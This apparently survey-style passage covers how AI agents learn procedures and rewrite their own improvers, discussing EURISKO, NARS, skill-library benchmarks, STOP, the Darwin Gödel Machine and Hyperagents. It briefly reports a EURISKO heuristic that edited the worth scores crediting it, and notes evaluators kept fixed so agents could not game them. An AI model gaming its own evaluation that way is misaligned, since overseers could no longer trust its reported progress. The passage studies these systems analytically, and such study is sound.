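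Lenat's explanation of why the programs worked also changed. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, he and Brown recall that adding heuristics as another field to explore had seemed straightforward but proved much harder. They came to think that AM had succeeded because of how it represented mathematics. Its concepts were short programs in Lisp, a language with roots in mathematics, so a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept.

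A Lisp program can define two lists as equal if their first elements are equal and the remaining lists are equal. If AM deletes the condition about first elements, the program checks only that both lists end together, so it tests whether they have the same length. This leads easily to the concept of number. The same kind of deletion rarely improves written advice on how to do research.

EURISKO's slots were a partial remedy, because each held a meaningful part of a heuristic that the program could vary separately. But in each new field, people had to design a representation in which small changes made sense. The program also had to preserve this property as it built new concepts on old ones, or its discoveries would dwindle again. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) took the main lesson of Lenat's work on EURISKO to be that form and meaning must match closely.

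So a system needs to be able to read its procedures and also to get from one sensible version to another. Language models make the second step easier because they can take the meaning of advice into account when rewriting it, but they don't remove the problem of the heuristic that gained credit for others' discoveries.

### Understanding one's own design

EURISKO found better heuristics largely by trying variants, whereas Yudkowsky's "seed AI" would understand its own design and improve it deliberately. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) contrasts this kind of planning with evolution. Suppose an eye needs five genes, and each is present in 20% of a population. If the genes occur independently, only 1 individual in 3,125 has a complete eye (0.2⁵ = 0.00032), which is too few for selection to favour the combination. Evolution can build an eye only through stages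 that are each useful at the time.

A designer can plan all five parts and put them in together. Yudkowsky argues that once an AI has even primitive general intelligence, that intelligence becomes "a tool which can be used in the construction of further ...". The AI can then take over some of the designer's work on itself.

To improve its library, the repair agent might need a new format for notes, a search tool that reads the new format, and a new test for what to save. Each change alone would make things worse, so an agent that tried them one at a time and kept only improvements would reject all three. An agent that understood how they fit together could make them all at once.

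One objection is that modern AI systems have no such design to understand. Gradient descent produced the base model's weights, and neither the developers nor the model can tell from those weights how it recognises a suspicious line of code. Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer even a small network that only added numbers. In Thórisson and colleagues' terms, the base model is one enormous component whose internal structure is hidden. A model can describe how it thinks, but the description may be wrong, and editing it wouldn't change the weights.

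This reply is strong for the weights but weak for the scaffold, which the repair agent can read in full. Even for weights, partial understanding can be enough, as it was for the household agent that traced its endless deliberation to one direction in its hidden states. A system can also change itself without much understanding if it tests the changes, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. Present agents can make planned, coordinated changes to the parts of themselves that were written as code or text, but those parts depend on a model whose weights were learned in training.

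### Pei Wang's objection to a separate improver

All of this assumes that a system has some identifiable process that improves it, an assumption the AI researcher Pei Wang rejects. Wang's reasoning system, NARS, works on the assumption that it never has enough knowledge or computing time. *A General Theory of Intelligence* says that learning in such a system is the long-term effect of reasoning, not an "improving routine" added to a "working routine".

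Suppose NARS ran the repair agent and believed, from 8 successes in 10 attempts, that shrinking the input leads to the fault. If it then shrinks another input and finds the fault, an ordinary inference step combines the new evidence with the old, and the belief now rests on 9 successes in 11 attempts. NARS also raises the priority of beliefs that prove useful, which gives them more of its limited time. These updates change how the system will behave later without running a separate learning program.

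NARS acquires procedures in the same way. It builds a compound action out of simpler ones only when the compound solves a current task. It adjusts the action's standing according to how well it performs, and gradually forgets actions that are rarely useful. Thórisson and colleagues, including Wang, count this as self-programming.

If Wang is right, at least some systems have no separate learning procedure to find and replace with a better one, because what looks like learning is spread over everything they do. Such a system might still get better at learning, since its beliefs about what is worth attending to affect what it learns next.

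But some parts of NARS stay the same. Wang attributes its behaviour to its design, meaning its built-in inference rules and control algorithms, and its experience. The design limits what NARS can become, and experience determines what it becomes within those limits. If a better inference rule exists outside that design, NARS has no obvious way to adopt it. Unlike NARS, most language-model agents have a separate improvement routine, often a prompt to review the model's recent work, and a developer can identify the file that contains it.

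### Whether the improver is part of the agent

*Generalized Agent Iteration* (Yuan, 2026) gives a general way to describe these differences. It extends generalized policy iteration, a standard account of reinforcement learning as a cycle of estimating how well the current policy does and then changing it. The rule for changing the policy and the standard of success stay outside the agent.

Yuan describes an agent as a configuration of parts that can change and asks, among other things, whether the standard that measures the agent has a basis outside it. Depending on the answer, Yuan calls a system anchored, subject to goal drift, or fully self-referential. EURISKO's fleets faced an outside standard when they fought simulated battles under Traveller's published rules. But its heuristics' worth scores came from records that the heuristics could edit, and one heuristic did edit them.

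The other question is the test for recursion. If the mechanism that improves the agent is outside it, the process is ordinary policy improvement, however many rounds it runs. If the mechanism is one of the agent's own changeable parts, the process is recursive self-improvement. Several systems come out like this:

| System | What can change | What makes the changes | Is the improver part of the agent? |
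|---|---|---|---|
| *EvoAgent* | The user's profile, memory and skills | Fixed review prompts, extraction rules and update logic | No |
| NARS | Goals, beliefs, actions and concepts | Fixed inference rules, guided by changing beliefs | Depends on whether the beliefs count |
| EURISKO | Concepts and heuristics | Heuristics, with Lenat's help | Largely |

*EvoAgent* draws the same conclusion about its own system and does not claim recursive self-improvement. Systems are harder to classify when what they can change includes part of the improver. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner one, and both have the same tree-search design. The rewrites can change how the inner agent chooses among candidate solutions, but the outer loop chooses among rewritten agents by a fixed rule. Hyperagents, another recent system, goes further by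 making the improving agent itself editable.

The test is useful because a developer can apply it by checking which files the agent can write to, but write access doesn't show that the recursion achieves anything. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on Duan and colleagues, calls recursion structural if a change that the system inherits controls a later round of improvement. It calls structural recursion effective if the successors also do better in an independent comparison with similar budgets.

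In robotics, few systems have met even the structural condition. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) found that most work improves the robot but leaves the improvement process unchanged. Luo and colleagues also require the improver to use what it has gained to help produce its own next improvement. They found robots that had improved their behaviour and their learning procedures, and some whose improvers had gained new knowledge or tools. None of the physical studies had isolated a gain from the recursion itself.

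## The argument for the procedure route, and whether learned procedures accumulate

An agent that can rewrite its own improver may still gain nothing from doing so. The case that it will gain, and keep gaining, by learning procedures has five premises:

1. Learned procedures accumulate and make later learning easier.
2. The improver is itself a procedure, so better procedures can make a better improver.
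3. The parts that stay fixed, above all the base model's weights, set no low ceiling.
4. The system can tell good changes from bad ones.
5. The gains don't shrink faster than the improver improves.

If all five are true, an agent with frozen weights can keep getting better at improving itself, which is the strong claim. The weak claim, that procedure learning is a step toward recursive self-improvement, requires only milder forms of three of them.

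| Premise | For the weak claim | For the strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Procedures accumulate | Some learned procedures help with later learning | They keep helping as the library grows |
| 2. Better procedures make a better improver | This happens at least once | It keeps happening |
| 3. No low ceiling | Not needed | The base model can carry out whatever the agent learns |
| 4. Good changes are recognisable | The evaluator, who may be a person, is right often enough for the changes to help overall | The evaluator stays reliable as the changes become more ambitious |
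| 5. Gains don't fade too fast | Not needed | Each round leaves enough for the next one to find |

Suppose the repair agent rewrites its method-writing instruction once, and the methods it saves from then on are better. The next rewrite might achieve nothing, or the base model might soon be unable to follow the methods the agent saves. Either outcome would make the strong claim false, but the first rewrite would still be a step toward recursive self-improvement.

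The first premise can be false even if every procedure in the library is correct, because a correct procedure still takes time to find and can keep the system from using a better one.

### When more rules make a system slower

AI researchers encountered this in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a problem-solving system that learned from its own searches. After solving a problem, it worked out why a choice had succeeded or failed and turned the explanation into a control rule. If the repair agent worked this way, it might learn not to run the tests on a program that doesn't compile. Such rules shorten a search by ruling out dead ends. But PRODIGY had to check its rules against the current situation at every step. As it learned more rules, checking them could take longer than the searching they saved, so learning could make the system slower. Researchers called this the utility problem.

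Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, stated the condition for avoiding it: the total benefit of using the knowledge must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. For a single rule, the system should keep it if

chance that the rule applies × time saved when it applies > time taken to check it

and delete it otherwise. Suppose the repair agent makes 1,000 choices during a repair, and each rule takes 2 milliseconds to check at each choice. One rule applies at 1% of choices and saves 500 milliseconds each time. Per choice, it saves 0.01 × 500 = 5 milliseconds and costs 2, so it shortens the repair by 3 seconds. Another rule saves just as much when it applies, but applies at only 0.2% of choices. It saves 1 millisecond per choice and costs 2, so it lengthens the repair by a second.

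If the agent has ten of the common rules and a hundred of the rare ones, and their effects add up, the common rules save 30 seconds per repair and the rare ones add 100, so each repair takes 70 seconds longer than if the agent had learned nothing.

The savings from different rules also often overlap. If two of the common rules steer the agent away from the same dead end, together they save 5 milliseconds but use 4, for a net gain of 1. Adding a third rule against that dead end makes the net result a loss, although each of the three would pass the test on its own.

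Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, pointed out that most earlier systems of this type didn't compare the time spent checking rules with the time saved by using them. PRODIGY estimated both from practice problems. Other researchers reduced the checking time by writing faster matching algorithms or by checking rules less often. *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures* compares two planning programs and reports that one checked its rules at every choice, and the growing time this took cancelled any improvement from using them. The other checked its rules only when it looked up an old plan to reuse, and its matching time stayed low. In the repair example, checking a rule once per repair would take 2 milliseconds instead of 2 seconds.

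No method solves the utility problem in every case. *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions* credits that result to Minton's 1990 journal article, but argues that a system can avoid the problem by learning only the kinds of rules it can index well. So the utility problem limits how a library can grow but doesn't prevent growth.

### What a large library costs a language model

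Language-model agents use more tokens and make more wrong choices when their skill library is large. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) measured token use by testing GPT-5.2 Codex with libraries of different sizes. When the agent loaded every skill, it used an average of 1.93 million tokens with 500 skills and 5.84 million with 2,000. When it retrieved only skills that resembled the task, it used between 1.1 and 1.24 million. Loading every skill gave slightly better results with 200 skills, but in larger libraries the agent did better when it also retrieved the skills that its chosen skills depend on.

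Wrong choices are harder to avoid. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could pick the right skill from a list. They chose correctly over 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. (The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* reports 64% with 256 skills for the same experiment, which doesn't match the paper's figures.) Both models are old, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current agents.

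Newer models often make a different mistake, which is to open no skill at all. *Skill-Use* (2026) placed one relevant skill among up to 29 irrelevant ones. Performance dropped mainly as the library grew from 1 to 10 skills, then changed little. In the larger libraries, most failures came from agents that never opened a skill. A better search tool would not help those agents unless something prompted them to search.

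Search itself can scale well, though with some loss of accuracy. *SkillZip* (2026) expanded a library from 200 to 100,000 skills while keeping the queries the same. Its method, which compares the query with sections of skills instead of whole packages, ranked the right skill first 78.3% of the time in the small library and 65.1% in the large one. A rival method fell from 72.1% to 41.8%.

The keep-or-delete rule still applies, with success rates in place of milliseconds. Suppose a new skill is relevant to 1% of the repair agent's jobs and raises its success rate on those jobs by 30 percentage points, which adds 0.3 points overall. If the skill also makes the agent overlook other skills, and this lowers its overall success rate by 0.5 points, the library is better without it.

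### Skills written without experience

Whether agents can write procedures worth keeping is a separate question. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without skills on professional tasks with automatic pass-or-fail tests. The first version, from February 2026, covered 7 combinations of model and scaffold in 7,308 runs. Skills written and selected by people raised the pass rate by 16.2 percentage points. When models used skills they had written themselves, the pass rate was on average 1.3 points lower than without skills.

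A later version has 87 tasks and 18 combinations, and human-written skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. This gain of 16.6 points is almost the same as before, but the self-written skills did much worse. Li and colleagues tested them on three of the combinations:

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
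| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The experiment behind this table didn't let agents learn procedures from experience, so the results don't show that agents can't learn useful ones. In one session, an agent read the task, could look through its files, and had to write skills without solving the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills. The agent that wrote them had never seen its method fail, so the skills could contain only what the model already knew or could find in the files.

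The human-written skills often supplied something the agent would not have used by itself. In one task, agents had to find which river stations had flooded. Without a skill, they improvised thresholds and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the statistical distribution American government hydrologists use for flood frequency and the code to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

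Li and colleagues also read a small sample of runs to find out why self-written skills did harm. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so their content can't explain those results. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up the effort needed for the task. In one case the agent followed its own skill, which wrongly gave a scanned object's measurements in millimetres, and calculated a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed that task's test to accept the millimetre reading too, so even this error is debatable. In the clearest success, the agent had looked at the files and written a skill that listed the exact faulty components, so the skill essentially contained the answer to that one task.

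Human-written skills also did harm on 13 of the 87 tasks, for example by prescribing a heavy method where a simple one would have worked. Tasks that came with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. This fits the utility problem, but the tasks also differed, so the number of skills may not be the cause.

The agents in these tests also had the right skills readily available. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence on skills comes from hand-picked skills and agents with no memory of earlier work. It proposes a benchmark that would vary both, but does not yet report results.

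### Skills learned from examples and feedback

In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing learning. They gave a model one example of a task, had it write skills, and tested those skills on several variations of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the solving, so the results differed mainly because of the skills. It passed 10.2% of the time without skills and 74.5% with human-written ones. With learned skills, it averaged between 27% and 31%, depending on the learning method. The best combination of learning method and skill-writing model reached 38.8%, which closes about 45% of the gap between no skills and human-written ones.

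Most of these 20 tasks came from SkillsBench, where self-written skills had hurt performance. Zhong and colleagues altered the tasks and kept only versions that an agent usually fails without a skill. If an agent passes only a tenth of the time, a bad skill can't lower its pass rate by much, which probably explains part of the difference. The selection also favours human-written skills, because each task had to be solvable with them.

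The learned skills fell short because they left out parts of the method that every variation needed. Memorising the original example was not the problem, since the skills worked about as well on new variations as on that example.

Zhong and colleagues then let Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise its skills over four rounds on office tasks. When the model attempted the task and reviewed its own work, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. When it could question a teacher model that had access to the human-written skills, accuracy rose through all four rounds. Revision helped when each round brought in information that the model didn't have. Few agents have a teacher that already knows the method, but a failing program test also provides outside information, and the repair agent gets a failing test on every job.

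### Skills or a long memory

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether learned procedures accumulate over a long run of work. It contains sequences of 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The subtasks get harder and often require abilities used in earlier ones. In finance, for instance, they progress from basic calculations to market analysis to strategic decisions. After each subtask, the agent receives feedback and may write a new skill or revise an old one.

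Agents that worked through a sequence did better than agents that started afresh on every subtask, in 14 of 15 combinations of model and domain. But an agent in the middle of a sequence has its earlier work and feedback in its context as well as its skills. To separate the two, Guan and colleagues ran a version in which the agent kept the context but couldn't write skills. Average scores for two models in three domains were:

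| What the agent kept | Score (out of 1) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| Past context and feedback | 0.585 |
| Past context and feedback, plus a skill library | 0.582 |

On average, then, the skills added nothing. This is a serious problem for the first premise, because the gain usually credited to a skill library came entirely from remembering past work.

But the average combines different results for two types of question. On questions with one exact answer, the library helped in five of six comparisons and made no difference in the sixth. On open-ended questions, agents without a library did better in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help an agent follow fixed procedures but make it rely too heavily on earlier solutions when a task calls for something new.

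The comparison also favours memory in one respect, because it doesn't test what happens when the record of past work no longer fits in the context. Every agent with a skill library also had that record, so the experiment measures only what skills add to it. A repair agent can't keep ten thousand old repairs in its prompt, and must search or summarise them. In an online discussion of *ContinualSkillBench*, a reply that appears to come from its developers said that retrieving past records had done worse than keeping them all in context. That result is preliminary, but it suggests that a long memory loses some of its advantage once an agent has to search it.

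An agent can also keep both procedures and the episodes behind them. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, designed a memory in which each procedure or note refers back to its source episodes, so the agent can check what happened. With GPT-6 Astra, an agent using this memory reached 16 of 24 milestones toward defeating Minecraft's Ender Dragon, compared with 12.7 with the best rival memory. On a circuit-design benchmark, it scored 0.440, compared with 0.400 with the best rival and 0.267 without lasting memory. These scores are for the whole memory system, so they don't show how much the procedures contributed.

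Guan and colleagues found that the quality of a library depends on the model that writes it. GPT-4o, the weakest model they tested, saved more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. It tended to write a narrow skill for each task instead of combining related ones. Counting skills would therefore wrongly suggest that GPT-4o had learned more.

### Moving a skill to another job or another model

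A procedure that works only where the agent learned it can't contribute much to later learning. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* with AFTER, a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks across six professional roles and 22 skills. An agent's initial skills raised its task completion rate by an average of 2.8 percentage points. One round of revision, in which another model analyzed the failures and rewrote the skills, added another 5.2 points.

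Such gains did not carry over from one role to another. Belikova and colleagues developed and tested a skill for handling PDF files on project managers' tasks, where it improved results by 11.7 points. A skill developed and tested on data scientists' tasks improved results by 6.2 points. Using either role's skill for the other lowered results by between 4.8 and 7.5 points. Project managers mostly need summaries from a PDF, while data scientists need the data in it, and each skill had become specialised for one purpose. An agent could not have told this from the file name and description.

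Skills transferred between models much better when they drew on several models' records. These skills led to 73.1% accuracy on test tasks, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills drawn from a single model's records. Weaker models' records were more useful than stronger models', perhaps because they contain more mistakes to learn from.

Belikova and colleagues also compared five systems for revising skills. With narrow experience, EvoSkill improved by 14.9 points on its training tasks but got 2.7 points worse on new ones. With more varied experience, another system, Hermes, improved by 3.7 points on its training tasks and 18.0 on new ones. Averaged over all five systems, skills from narrow experience lowered scores on new tasks by 0.2 points, while skills from varied experience raised them by 4.9. An agent that judged its skills by its scores on the training tasks would often keep the wrong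 ones.

### Two ways for a library to fail

The PDF skills were too specific, but a skill can also be too general. *SkillGLoW* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied both failures on 147 tasks in mathematics, command-line work, software repair and household chores. If an agent merges everything it learns into one document, the document turns into general advice that the model already follows. If it saves an entry for every task, the library keeps growing and each entry stays tied to the task it came from.

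Their remedy is to group tasks into families by method instead of subject and store one procedure for each family. Each procedure covers only when the method applies, its main steps and its common failures. In one family of household tasks, the agent has to examine an object under a lamp. Its notes on a single task ran to 989 words and ranked the furniture where a lamp might stand. The family's procedure took 440 words and replaced the ranking with an instruction to look for the lamp among the visible objects. With this procedure, the agent completed tasks it had previously failed, which involved an alarm clock, a book and a cell phone.

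Yan and colleagues tested these ways of storing experience with three frozen models:

| What the agent had | Average gain over no skills |
|---|---|
| One merged document | +2.0 points |
| Saved workflows, retrieved for each task | +5.0 |
| Family procedures after one round | +11.2 |
| Family procedures at their best | +17.2 |

The saved workflows also came from one round of experience, so +5.0 against +11.2 is the fairest comparison in the table. The 17.2 figure is inflated because it is the best of several rounds, measured on the same tasks that produced the procedures. On 60 household tasks the agents had never seen, the procedures raised success from 73.9% to 83.9%. On 30 new software repairs, where every program was different, one model went from 40.0% to 45.6%. These smaller gains are better evidence that procedures accumulate, because they can't come from remembering answers.

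The number of stored procedures depends on how many distinct methods the tasks require, so fixing a thousand similar bugs needn't add a thousand entries. Yan and colleagues' libraries were 3.6 times smaller than libraries with one entry per task. A smaller library also eases the utility problem, because each stored procedure is more likely to be useful.

Models can group tasks badly. One model created a single family from eight command-line tasks, including a debugging session, a database recovery and the construction of a circuit from logic gates. The resulting procedure fixed one task and broke another. To catch such mistakes, the system tests each revised library on real tasks before accepting it, and it rejected 7 of 26 revisions. By the final round, the accepted libraries averaged a gain of 14.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the libraries proposed in that round.

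How finely an agent should divide its library depends on how much its tasks have in common. On the original household tasks, a rival system that optimised a single document usually did better than family procedures. Those tasks all use the same few actions, so one method covers most of them.

### When procedures accumulate

Procedures accumulate when later tasks need the same methods as earlier ones. Gains on new tasks closely fit this pattern. They were about 10 points for household chores of a familiar kind and about 6 for repairs to unfamiliar programs, but performance fell when a skill moved to a role that used it differently. Each procedure must also include something the agent would not otherwise have done, whether that comes from a test result, a person or another model's experience. The agent must merge related procedures as it learns and open them when they apply.

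Under these conditions, the evidence supports the first premise well enough for the weak claim but not for the strong claim, because the task sequences tested are too short. Guan and colleagues' sequences stop at 100 tasks, and Yan and colleagues' at 53. SkillZip's library of 100,000 skills shows that an agent can search a very large collection, but no agent built that library by learning the skills one after another and using the early ones to find the later ones.

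That last step matters because part of the premise is that procedures make later *learning* easier. Most of these benchmarks measure performance on later tasks, not whether an agent learned its hundredth procedure with less effort than its first. The best support comes from older systems. Voyager needed fewer attempts to write programs for new tasks when it had its library, and DreamCoder found a sorting program it could not have found without the functions it had already learned. In both, the procedures were code that could call other code, which combines more reliably than written advice, and the system could run each new program to see what it did.

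The keep-or-delete rule gives one reason to expect more from procedures in the improver. If a debugging method applies to 1% of jobs, each use must save more than a hundred times the work of checking whether it applies. The repair agent's instruction for writing methods applies after every job, so it only needs to save slightly more work than it adds. However, a bad instruction also does damage after every job.

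## Whether better procedures make a better improver

According to the second premise, a repair agent that adopts a better instruction for writing methods will improve faster from then on than it would have with the old instruction. Testing this requires comparing improvers, because an agent's scores can keep rising even if its improver never changes. Since 2023, several groups have made such comparisons possible by building systems that rewrite their own scaffold while the weights stay frozen.

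### A program that improves its own code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an early example. Its improver is a short program with three inputs: a program to improve, a function that scores programs, and a language model. The developers wrote the first version, which prompts the model for several improved versions of the input program and returns the highest-scoring one.

Since the improver is also a program, it can take its own code as input. For this it needs a function that scores improvers. STOP uses the average score of the programs that an improver produces on practice tasks, and calls it the meta-utility, û. Each round is then

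Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

where Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model. Suppose the first improver's programs score 60% on average. It writes three new versions of itself, whose programs average 57%, 61% and 68%. It returns the last of these, and that version does the rewriting in the next round.

With GPT-4, later improvers did better on average on new instances of the practice task. With the weaker GPT-3.5, they did worse, even though the starting program and method were the same. GPT-4 rediscovered standard search techniques, such as keeping several candidates at once or combining pairs of candidates to make new ones. GPT-3.5 could run the same self-improvement loop, but its ideas were not good enough for the loop to help.

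STOP chooses improvers by how well they improve other programs, on the assumption that the best ones will also be the best at improving themselves. Researchers building later systems had to examine that assumption more closely.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP rewrites one short program, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites a complete coding agent. It takes part of its name from the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with a single agent, a frozen language model that can run shell commands and edit files, and then repeats five steps:

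1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent attempted, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and 50 more if it does well enough on those.
5. If the child still works, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

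The choice of parent favours agents with high scores and few children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, use a similar rule and give its formula. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is its score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is its number of working children. Suppose m is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores only 0.4 but has no children gets 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it.

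Keeping weaker agents helps with changes that improve results only in combination, such as the repair agent's new note format and the search tool that reads it. The archive can keep an agent that has only the new format, and a later child can add the search tool.

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks in several programming languages, its score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks it used during the search. The gain was smaller on the full benchmark, most of which was new to it, with the score rising from 14.2% to 30.7%.

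These gains in coding count as gains in self-improvement only if an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code. That is plausible for the repair agent, because its scaffold is a program like the ones it repairs. An agent that answers customers' letters could get better at its job without getting any better at debugging its scaffold. The developers fixed the step that proposes changes, the choice of parents and the archive, so even the repair agent can't improve those.

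### Good agents with poor descendants

An agent might score well because of a narrow trick and still be a poor starting point for further work. The developers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, found that an agent's benchmark score does not always match the quality of its descendants. They therefore changed the system to choose parents using clade-level metaproductivity, which rates an agent by how well its whole clade performs. Ren and colleagues explain that the name comes from the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

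For example, suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks and its descendants average 42%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 55%. A rule based on the agents' own scores favours A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B because its descendants score higher.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the developers also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate the Gödel machine. No real system has access to that value, because it depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the descendants it has produced so far.

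An improver's descendants are better evidence of its ability than its own score, but their scores also depend on where the search began. Suppose one improver starts with a library that has an obvious gap and gains 8 points, while a rival starts with a library that is already good and gains 2. The rival might gain more if both started with the same library. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Learning from Revision Consequences*: "a good branch is not necessarily a good improver".

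Their method, HMED, deals with this by testing each change an agent proposes to its instructions for discovering skills. It restores the library and history from the point where the problem arose, then runs the search with the old instructions and again with the new ones. It repeats the comparison from one other starting point and adopts the new instructions if they produce larger gains on average. It also records every comparison, so a rejected change can still guide later proposals.

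This is close to the controlled comparison needed to test recursive self-improvement, although with only two starting points, a lucky run can still decide the result. Feng and colleagues tested HMED with two models on three benchmarks, and it had the best average performance in all six combinations. The learned instructions still worked after the researchers froze them and emptied the skill library, so the benefit didn't come only from saved skills.

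### Hyperagents

Zhang and colleagues wanted self-improvement to work outside coding, so they removed the assumption that the agent's task resembles editing code. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent performs the task, and the meta agent, the improver, rewrites the program. The meta agent is part of that program, so it can rewrite itself too. The archive and the choice of parents work as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

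The first meta agent was simple. Its main instruction was to modify any part of the code, and it was given the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left. In one experiment, the system had to improve at two tasks at the same time: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot.

Over 100 rounds, the meta agents built themselves tools, all of which are stored procedures that serve the improver. One tool recorded each generation's scores and calculated whether they were rising. Another stored notes for later generations. A note on paper review described generation 55 as the most accurate but too harsh and generation 64 as better balanced, and it included a suggestion to combine the two. Another tool checked for lopsided answers. It flagged a reviewer that was accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49%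 of the time. After a correction, accuracy rose to 63%.

To find out whether they made it a better improver, Zhang and colleagues defined improvement@k. An improver gets k rounds to produce better task agents from a given starting agent, and nothing may change the improver during those rounds. Then

improvement@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

with the best agent chosen on separate validation tasks. If the starting agent scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new ones scores 0.45, improvement@50 is 0.25.

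They measured it on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, where the score is the share of grades that match the experts'. From each of five earlier runs they took one hyperagent to transfer. They chose it by a growth score, the average gain of its descendants, with each gain multiplied by 0.6 for every generation that separates the descendant from the agent. For an agent that scores 0.40, with children at 0.50 and 0.35 and a grandchild at 0.60, the growth score is

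(0.10 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.36) / 3 = 0.034

They then undid the changes to either the task agent or the meta agent, so they could transfer each part without the other.

| What they transferred | Improvement@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Only the task agent | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Only the improver | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
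| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The clearest evidence that better procedures can make a better improver comes from a test of producing mathematics graders. An improver that had learned from paper review and robotics tasks did far better on this test than the improver it descended from, and it did almost as well without the task agent it had developed alongside. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine had an improvement@50 of 0.0 on the same test, even though Zhang and colleagues had adapted that system by hand to the earlier tasks.

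The gain is less impressive than it looks. The starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so its score did not measure how well the underlying model can grade. Much of the 0.63 may come from fixing the format, which would let the model's existing ability count toward the score. The original improver failed to fix the format in most runs, so it was also a weak baseline.

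A separate run started from a working grader, designed by people, that scored 0.670. After 200 rounds with a transferred improver, the best new grader scored 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. This four-point gain on a working system is probably a better guide to what these improvers can do than a 63-point gain on a broken one.

The advantage of transfer also shrank over a longer run. After 200 rounds of changing themselves, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and fresh ones reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred hyperagents improved faster at first, but there was no clear evidence that their earlier learning let them go further.

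Zhang and colleagues matched the number of rounds in these comparisons but not the amount of computation. A hyperagent may call the language model more often within a round, up to a time limit, so some of an improver's advantage could come from using more computation per round.

Several parts of the system stayed fixed in the main experiments, including the model, the tasks, the rule for choosing parents and the evaluator, which the agents could otherwise have learned to game. In a side experiment, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which at first picked them at random. In every run, they wrote versions of a well-known rule that balances high scores against options the system has rarely tried. The average test score on the two original tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' rules and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. The differences were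 not statistically significant, and the results give no evidence that the agents could write a better rule than people could.

### Improvers written as instructions

A hyperagent's improver is mostly code. *FreeEvolve* (Kong, Hui et al., 2026) tested an improver that consists of Claude Code and a page of instructions, which is much closer to the repair agent's instruction for writing methods. The page explains how to run a whole campaign of changes to another agent, including which tasks to test, when to repeat a close comparison and when to stop. People wrote a short first version, and a second copy of the improver then revised it, judging each new version by the agents produced with it.

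Kong and colleagues froze the revised instructions and used them to improve a new agent, with the same budget as the first version. Across four benchmarks, the first version improved the agent by an average of 0.6 points, and the revised versions added another 6.9 points. The revised versions also did better on every benchmark than instructions a model had rewritten without seeing any results, so the gain came from experience, not just from better wording.

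The revised instructions did not help in every case. Each row below gives a new agent's score after an improver worked on it with one set of instructions.

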